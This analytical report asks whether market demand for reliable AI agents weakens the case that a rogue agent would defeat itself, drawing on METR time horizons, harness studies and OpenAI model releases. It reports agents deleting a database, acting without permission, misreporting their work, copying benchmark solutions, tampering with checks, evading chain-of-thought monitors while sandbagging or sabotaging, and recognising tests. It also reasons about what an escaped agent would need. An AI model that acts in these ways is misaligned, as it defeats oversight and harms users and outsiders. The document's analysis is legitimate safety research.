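| Robustness | Can it cope with broken tools, new formats and reworded requests? | Good with broken tools and new formats, uneven with reworded requests |
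| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | Confidence closer to the real success rate in recent models, but mixed results at telling right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | Does it keep to the rules, and how serious are its breaches? | Fewer breaches by recent models; wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The main measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all the tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on repeated attempts at one task. An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the customer knows what to expect from both. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

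Rabanser and colleagues found only a small rise in overall reliability over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The study used measures designed to separate reliability from accuracy, and accuracy, or how often agents succeed, rose much faster. A customer who needs a 90% success rate gains from higher accuracy even if the remaining failures are no easier to predict. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and relied on an AI model to judge safety breaches. The newest models it covers, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before GPT-6 Astra.

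Predictability is valuable to a customer and would also be valuable to a rogue agent. At a 90% success rate, the agent in the earlier example gains the customer 70 per job if someone checks everything and nothing if nobody does. If the agent flags the fifth of its jobs that it is least sure about, and all its mistakes are among them, the customer can check only those. Checking then costs 4 per job, averaged over all its jobs, and the customer gains 86 per job.

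A rogue agent with the same self-knowledge would be less likely to attack too early, so customers who pay developers to reduce overconfidence may also be making titotal's warning shots rarer. An agent that can judge its chances of handling a refund correctly may still misjudge its chances at something it has never tried, such as an escape. Still, the self-defeat argument depends on the agent's self-knowledge as well as its success rate.

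### The case that customers also buy obedience

The safety dimension has the opposite implication, because keeping to the rules is part of what customers mean by reliability. An agent that breaks them is a bad purchase however skilled it is. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

The break-even rule can include this kind of damage. Suppose an agent always completes its job, but has a probability *u* of doing something forbidden, at a cost *D*. Using it pays only if *uD* is less than *V*, the value of the job. If the job is worth 100 and a deleted database would cost 100,000, *u* has to be below one in a thousand. Customers with a lot to lose therefore have a strong reason to pay for agents that stay within their instructions. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, the firms that got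 the most from AI were much more likely than others to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

If this demand is strong enough, the market could reduce the danger from rogue agents even as it makes agents more capable. The agents people buy would not try to escape even if they could, which would be reassuring even though the self-defeat argument would be no stronger.

OpenAI presents obedience as a selling point. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, says the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also based a test on one of the 2026 break-ins to see whether a model would exceed its authority when a task was difficult or impossible. Without added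 safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026).

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and in late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. But it also continued without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. In some tests it misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet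 the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was better at something customers want. This is the best single piece of evidence that a developer will give up a sale over disobedience. However, no customer had the chance to reject the model, and OpenAI was under scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Fear of another incident may have influenced the decision as much as fear of lost sales.

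The case also shows why obedience and competence can conflict. An agent has to persist through obstacles to do its job well, but it becomes dangerous if it treats a refusal of access as one more obstacle. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Asking permission also takes up the customer's time. If each question takes 2 units of time in the earlier example, ten questions take as much time as a full check of the work. Customers therefore have some reason to prefer an agent that asks fewer questions.

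### What OpenAI released instead

By November 2026, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers and developers. The company had expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the main results from the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra release, on most alignment tests, especially those involving agent work, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

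OpenAI seems to have recovered most of the ground that GPT-6.1 Astra lost, though the summary includes no separate result for staying within scope. Reporting remained a weakness, but this time it did not prevent a release. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, customers got a model that did better on professional work at a lower cost, with roughly the same results on alignment. Customers and developers may treat obedience as a minimum standard, so that once a model is obedient enough to sell, better work at a lower price wins more business than more obedience. A single sequence of releases can't establish this explanation, but the explanation fits the break-even rule, in which reducing *u* is worth little once *uD* is small compared with *V*.

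thezvi is more pessimistic. He expects alignment tests to become more misleading and the challenge of controlling models to grow, so to him, level scores mean that developers are losing ground.

### Aims that do not show

A customer can penalise only disobedience that somebody notices. Suppose two agents keep a shop's books equally well for a year. One would follow its instructions in any situation, while the other would copy itself to an outside computer if it had a good chance of getting away with it. If no such chance comes up, their accounts are identical, and the shop will pay the same for both. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intends.

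Even actual violations can go unnoticed. If the shop detects only one forbidden act in ten, it will estimate *u* at a tenth of its true value and pay for too little obedience. Detection is especially slow in some kinds of work. Pan and colleagues describe agents that prepare insurance approvals, where a mistake may surface only later, through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment. Violations are even harder to detect when an agent gives an incomplete account of its work.

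Developers can examine a model more closely than customers can, by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and setting up situations that ordinary jobs never produce. But OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it escaped detection while deliberately doing badly or carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had mostly told the model to evade the monitors in these tests, so the results are evidence that it can evade them, but not that it would choose to. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring.

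The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already named this as a limit on what its alignment tests can establish. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use, so a perfect score for staying within scope is weaker evidence than it looks.

Some of the damage would also harm people who are not customers. The *L* and *D* in the break-even rule cover only the buyer's own losses. If the shop's agent breaks into a stranger's computer to finish a job sooner, the shop pays for the damage only if someone traces the break-in and forces it to. If an agent made a large-scale attempt to gain power, nearly all the victims would be outsiders, and the price of a bookkeeping agent would hardly reflect the risk to them.

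## How are agents made more reliable, and which gains travel with the model?

A developer can make a bookkeeping agent more reliable by training the model, by improving the harness around it, or by having the shop that uses it check its work. If the agent escaped, it would take its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and everything it had learned. It would lose the shop's checks, and it would have to rebuild the harness or manage without one. How much commercial reliability gains weaken the self-defeat argument therefore depends partly on where they come from.

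In the compounding model, a developer can make an agent more reliable by reducing the error rate per step, 1 − *p*, raising the share of errors that get repaired, *r*, or cutting the number of steps, *n*, that the agent has to get right. The developer can also run the whole job several times and keep the best result. Of the 1,547 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 584 deal with running agents and recovering from failure, 397 with memory, 182 with planning and 167 with training. Most of this research changes the software around the model, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may only be because software is easier to change.

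### Training the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts. Programming suits this method because running tests costs almost nothing. The training lowers 1 − *p*, and it can also raise *r* because an attempt still counts as successful if the agent makes a mistake and recovers.

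Long tasks make the reward less informative. If an agent gets 99 steps right and one wrong, the job fails, and a simple reward penalizes all hundred steps. Judging every step works better, and Chen and colleagues cite a mathematics experiment where it clearly beat judging only the final answer, but people had to label 800,000 steps. Many newer methods try to identify which steps deserve credit without human labels.

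The check also has to be hard to cheat. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a widely used set of programming tasks after finding, among other faults, that a leading model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Training a model on tasks with this loophole would teach it to copy solutions.

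Developers change many things between one model and the next, so it is hard to measure what reinforcement learning adds. In the adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models trained to reason before answering handled lists at least twenty times as long as those handled by models that answered directly. This gives a rough idea of the effect, since developers usually teach this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning, but the models differed in other ways too.

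Developers can also raise *r* by training a model to notice and repair its own errors, which models do poorly without outside help. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of three models. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors on its own. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but repaired only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because they were more deep-seated. After repairs, about 25% of GPT-3.5's answers would still be wrong, compared with about 5% of the strongest model's, not counting any right answers the models changed to wrong ones. These are old models answering questions, but Rahman and colleagues found something similar in newer agents. When nothing had visibly broken, an agent caught its first mistake in only about one run in seven.

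How much an agent checks its work seems to depend more on the model than on the harness. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses each. In every harness, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30% of their time on testing and similar checks, while Inkling spent 42% to 51% of its time reading and searching. Running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving the task, though agents may be more likely to test work that is already going well.

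### Improving the harness

On a long job, the record of earlier work can outgrow what a model can read at once. A harness can then summarise the record or store notes. This does little for any single step, but it stops the agent from losing track of what it has done and making more errors as the job goes on. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which better management of the record nearly doubled a small model's score when it could read only 20,000 tokens at a time.

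Summarising may help less when the model has a larger context window. In a test by Liu and Han, a harness that made no summaries ran out of context on 11 of 45 hard programming tasks, but the same model also failed most of those 11 tasks in two harnesses that did summarise.

Summaries and notes can also go wrong. Chen and colleagues report that seven memory systems averaged 27.9% accuracy on one test of facts that changed over time. They also cite evidence that summarising can erase safety rules. If an agent's instructions forbid it to touch the payroll, and payroll doesn't come up for the first three hours, a summary of what matters for the task may leave the rule out. The harness then makes the agent better at long jobs but less likely to follow its instructions, with no change to the model.

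A harness can also include a verifier, a separate model that judges the agent's work. Rahman and colleagues trained a small one, Scout, on 1,904 agent runs in programming and computer use, with every step labelled right or wrong. Scout first learned from written analyses of these runs. It then wrote four analyses of each run, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones that matched the labels. The reward multiplied Scout's score on right steps by its score on wrong steps, so calling every step right earned zero instead of the half marks an average would have given.

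They then had agents attempt each task several times and let Scout choose which attempt to keep.

| Test | Kind of work | Attempts per task | One attempt | Scout's choice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Computer use through a terminal | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | About 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 2.4 |
| BixBench | Analysing biological data | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | 3.1 |

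The largest gain, 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench, is less certain than it looks because the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain amounts to seven or eight of them. On SWE-bench, Scout beat the best agent in the comparison by only 1.2 points, as that agent solved 76.8% of the tasks in a single attempt.

The experiment also shows that extra attempts help little without a good judge. When Gemini 3.0 Flash, a much larger model, chose from the same Terminal-Bench attempts, the success rate was 80.9%, slightly below the 81.8% for one attempt. Choosing among finished attempts does not change *p* or *r* within any attempt. A verifier that caught mistakes while the agent was still working would raise *r*, but Rahman and colleagues did not measure that.

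Letting an agent run for longer is less useful than letting it start again. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received four times its usual allowance of tokens, but its time horizon barely changed. In the runs Dan and colleagues studied, the typical failed attempt was 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical successful one, so the agents that failed had mostly not given up early.

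Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which three different monitors outperformed three copies of a single monitor by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of compute. An agent that could check its work only with copies of itself would benefit less from checking than a customer who can buy models from several developers.

### Help from people and the customer's systems

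At a checkpoint, someone inspects the work so far and sends back anything faulty. Suppose a job has 500 steps and an agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If it checks only the finished job and starts over after each failure, it will need about 152 attempts on average, or 76,000 steps. If a perfect checker inspects every ten steps and the agent redoes each faulty block, it will need about 553 steps on average. Real checkers make mistakes, though, and with one who misses a tenth of the faulty blocks, the finished job will be correct only about 59% of the time.

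Software can do some of this inspection, but customers often want a person to approve important steps. There are few good measurements of how much human approval adds. Chen and colleagues describe a healthcare system in which AI agents act as nurse, physician and specialist, and the lower ranks absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors. An *r* of 0.24 would lengthen an agent's horizon by about a third, though human reviewers might catch more or fewer errors than these agents did.

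Approval is most valuable before an irreversible action, but such actions are hard to spot in advance. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they audited, including some in runs that counted as successes. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A simple scan for suspicious text missed 77% of them, so a harness that asked for approval only when a command looked dangerous would let many through.

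A customer can also give the agent less to do. If a job has 40 steps and ordinary software handles 30 of them, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes without an error in 90% of cases instead of 67%. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed laid out the sequence of work in advance like this. Evidence for the effect is limited. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists one result from the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut its tools from 15 to two. But when Liu and Han took away some of Claude Opus 5's tools, its score on the 45 hard programming tasks changed by at most one task.

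The customer's systems also help the agent recover. Part of a programming agent's *r* comes from tests that somebody else wrote.

The table sorts the methods by where the gain lies.

| Method | Main effect | Where the gain lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lowers 1 − *p*, can raise *r* | Weights |
| Training in self-repair | Raises *r* | Weights |
| Memory and summaries | Stop 1 − *p* rising during the job | Harness |
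| Verifiers | Pick the best attempt, or raise *r* during a run | Harness |
| Retries and parallel attempts | Give more chances at the whole job | Harness, plus computing power |
| Checkpoints and human approval | Raise *r* | Mostly people |
| Narrow workflows | Cut *n* | Customer's systems |

A rogue agent could use only the gains in the weights and the harness. It could keep the existing harness if it misused its position within the customer's systems, but it would need a new one if it escaped to another computer. It might not have to build everything itself, because Rahman and colleagues are releasing Scout and the data they trained it on.

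### How much the harness contributes

If most of the recent progress came from harnesses, an escaped agent might lose much of it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests that much of the recent advance probably came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than larger models. One way to test the harness part of this claim is to keep the model fixed and change the harness.

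Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with many tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, to see how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard programming tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed the outcome of 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

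Some combinations of model and harness stood out. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model, and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with another. The low score coincided with a simple fault in how OpenCode handled long answers. When an answer ran past the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue but OpenCode did not, and nearly all the runs that ended this way failed.

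Other comparisons of competent harnesses give similar results. Dan and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness on 642 programming tasks and found that success varied mostly by task and by chance. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation and the choice of harness 0.3%. For two of the models, scores varied by at most two points across harnesses, though Inkling's varied by 7.5. METR found no significant difference in time horizon when it moved Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 from its own general harnesses to ones that the models' developers had tuned for them. Liu and Han cite figures from the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

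Some reported harness effects are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of programming tasks in one harness and 34% in a general-purpose one. The gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed ten of fifteen customer-service tasks in one harness and six in another. The harness also matters more for some kinds of work than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models, where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on a web-browsing test, though with a wide margin of error.

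A likely explanation is that a badly matched harness can greatly reduce a model's performance, while a very good one adds little to an adequate one. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. An escaped agent would therefore need a working harness, but not necessarily a sophisticated one. The harness mini-SWE-agent is 100 lines long, according to its developers. With Claude Opus 5.5, it passed 37 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 36 or 37 for Claude Code and 38 for OpenCode. An agent that can repair large programs could probably write a similar harness, but it would also need a computer to run it on.

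These experiments don't settle Marcus's point about tools. The harnesses that Liu and Han compared all let the model run code, so the comparison cannot show how much worse the model would do without that ability. But a computer that could run an escaped agent could also run the code it writes. The experiments also gave the model what a customer would normally provide, including a clear description of each task and a working copy of the software.

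### Does training carry over to other kinds of work?

An escaped agent would keep its weights, but what it had learned might help only with the kind of work it trained on. To test this cleanly, researchers could train one copy of a model on programming alone, leave another copy without that training, and compare the two on long jobs of a different kind, such as bookkeeping. Comparing commercial models cannot replace this test, because developers train them on many kinds of work. A model that has improved at both programming and legal drafting may have practised both.

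Scout provides some evidence of transfer. It was trained on programming and computer use, but it also improved results in biology. That gain was only 3.1 points, though, and Scout judges work instead of doing it. Sinha and colleagues made up their adding task for the study, so developers are unlikely to have trained models for it, yet models trained to reason did far better. That suggests a general improvement in carrying out long sequences of steps, at least when each step is simple.

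Other training has transferred poorly even within programming. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the original models' scores varied much less. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer models became moderately more reliable at customer service but hardly at all on GAIA's research tasks. This difference suggests that reliability is not a single skill that improves across all tasks at once.

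Side effects of training can also carry over to other tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning on search tasks made a model worse at following instructions. A developer could therefore improve an agent at one kind of job and make it less obedient in others.

Marcus expects the recent methods to work best in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Rahman and colleagues' finding that recovery rates differ between programming and computer use fits that view, although it concerns performance rather than learning. An agent may learn to rerun its tests after every edit and apply the same care everywhere, but after emailing a supplier it has no test to run and has to wait for the reply.

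## How long a task can agents finish, and how fast is that growing?

The best-known measurements of agents' progress on long jobs come from tasks that software can check. On these tasks, METR's figures show agents going from jobs that take a human about four minutes in 2023 to jobs that take about twelve hours in early 2026. OpenAI and Google have since published far lower figures for the real work that agents do for their own staff. If METR's figures are the better guide to what an agent can do, the argument that a rogue agent would defeat itself will stop holding much sooner.

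### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon as a way to compare agents with people. METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

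Next, an agent attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the task's length in human time and *H* is the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance is

1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

The constant *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the success rate is one half. Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is a quarter of *H* if *b* is 1. An agent with *b* = 1 and a 50% horizon of four hours would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks.

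The horizon measures task difficulty, but people often mistake it for the time an agent can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, building a whole messaging app. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) The 50% horizon of Anthropic's best model at the time was about five hours.

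The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of finishing each task of that length.

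### From four minutes to twelve hours

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some leading models, with the range in which METR is 95% confident that the true value lies.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
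| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from the table METR published in January 2026 with an enlarged set of tasks. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), written in April after METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction makes the rows slightly inconsistent. For example, Lee gives about three hours for GPT-5.

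The 80% horizons are much shorter and have grown less evenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 27, both on METR's older tasks. The Decoder pointed out that 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, so Opus 4.5 had improved mainly on the longer tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. That is about nine times Opus 4.5's figure, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

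The estimated growth rate of the 50% horizon depends on the starting year. METR found that the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates correspond to growth of about 3.6 times, 7 times and 17 times a year.

Part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early points and higher late ones made the trend line steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

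By this point METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. If an agent solves some of the hardest tasks, the remaining ones do little to limit how high its estimate could go, which is why the range for Opus 4.6 stretches from 5 hours to 66. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

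Some agents had by then completed far larger projects. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons, perhaps because the specifications were so exact. The post also predicts that METR will struggle to create software tasks long enough to find the agents' limits.

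Without reliable measurements, people have extrapolated. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of test scores to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate depends on the old relationship between test scores and the length of tasks models can complete still holding in a range where nobody has checked it.

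### Longer tasks and tasks of judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on it. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. Agents' abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks whose answers software could check.

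Agents did worse on tasks that called for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks matter to METR because it wants to know how far agents can automate AI research, which involves choosing good experiments as well as coding them.

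Models have improved at the design task. In METR's grading, they were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while some newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish. Calculating a doubling time requires tasks with known lengths and clear successes, and there is no obvious way to measure how many hours of good judgement a test design takes.

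The difference fits what developers train for, since reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

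METR has measured horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A bookkeeping agent might therefore be able to finish a repair to the shop's software that would take a person ten hours, but only supplier negotiations that would take a person minutes.

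### What the tasks leave out

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about real work. His evidence comes largely from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Software has to be able to score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves other agents, as partners or rivals. Few require an agent to use a limited resource carefully, and very few have severe consequences for mistakes. An agent that breaks a program in METR's tests can usually try again, but a bookkeeping agent that pays the wrong supplier may not get the money back.

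METR accepts most of this. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and that a long horizon does not mean an agent could take over a job. But METR still treats the measure as a useful guide to the pace of progress despite these limits, while Witkin thinks it tells us almost nothing of substance.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. A majority of METR's testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they are not typical. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers start each task without knowing the project, while a professional at work already knows it. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

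An error in METR's task lengths changes the doubling time only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose METR lists one task as 100 times as long as another when it is really only 40 times as long, and the same distortion applies all along the scale. A doubling in METR's figures would then be an actual increase of about 74%, and a doubling time of 89 days would actually be about 111 days. This could be happening, because METR estimated the lengths of most of its long tasks. An error of this size would mean the trend is slower, but still there.

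A success rate of 50% is too low for many customers. METR also reports 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar pace. Witkin notes that these are much shorter than the 50% horizons and thinks people overinterpret even them. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, but measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. The claim of exponential growth at the reliability many customers want therefore rests on an assumption.

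Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. An agent told to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer, and an automatic check could count that as a success. METR searches its records for such cases with keywords and AI models, and several people then decide which runs to rescore. Their decisions can change a horizon substantially. Suppose an agent honestly solves half of its four-hour tasks and cheats on another tenth. With *b* = 1, its horizon is four hours if the cheating counts as failure and six if it counts as success. The effect on a leading model could be larger, because so few tasks are long enough to test it.

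### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often agents complete research tasks for the company's own staff. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a rough estimate of the time horizons they imply. The calculation below treats the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

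| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months, and it is much less certain because it lies far below two hours, where the data begin. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

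Naam reached a similar result. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools. The exact match with the table is partly luck, since the table's figure is not adjusted this way. He puts Google's 80% horizon at about nine minutes, based on a chart Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

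According to Naam, estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which would make them about nine hours and six hours. The estimates come from a rule of thumb, not from measurements. The rule is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so the gap is still large without the extrapolation.

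Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The high monitoring score matters less if researchers mainly need help with launching runs and writing that code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

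Researchers keep using agents despite their low success rates. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. The break-even rule predicts this when someone checks the results. Checking takes work, though, and TechRadar reports that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

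### Why real work looks so much harder

Some of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer, such as a contractor new to the project. At OpenAI the natural comparison is with a researcher who knows the code well and could work much faster. Naam cites an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold. At that ratio, 16 minutes of an expert's work would be equivalent to 2 hours 40 minutes of a newcomer's, and his 33-fold gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

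Real requests are also less clear than test questions. A researcher may leave out something that a colleague would know, or ask for something that can't be done. Such requests lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has *b* = 1 and 15% of its requests are impossible, whatever their length. Its 50% horizon falls by 30%, but its 80% horizon falls by 75%. If 20% of requests are impossible, it has no 80% horizon at all. This could explain why OpenAI's 50% horizon seems to have grown so much faster than its 80% horizon, since better models would succeed more often on the possible tasks but still fail the impossible ones.

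METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Code can pass every test and still be too badly written for a colleague to build on. TechRadar lists software quality, research judgement and planning experiments among the things that are still difficult for OpenAI's agents.

Only the last of these causes, and part of the one before it, are weaknesses in the agent itself. The change of units does not affect what an agent can do. An agent that chose its own tasks would not receive impossible requests from a careless researcher, but it would still face missing information and might set itself an impossible task.

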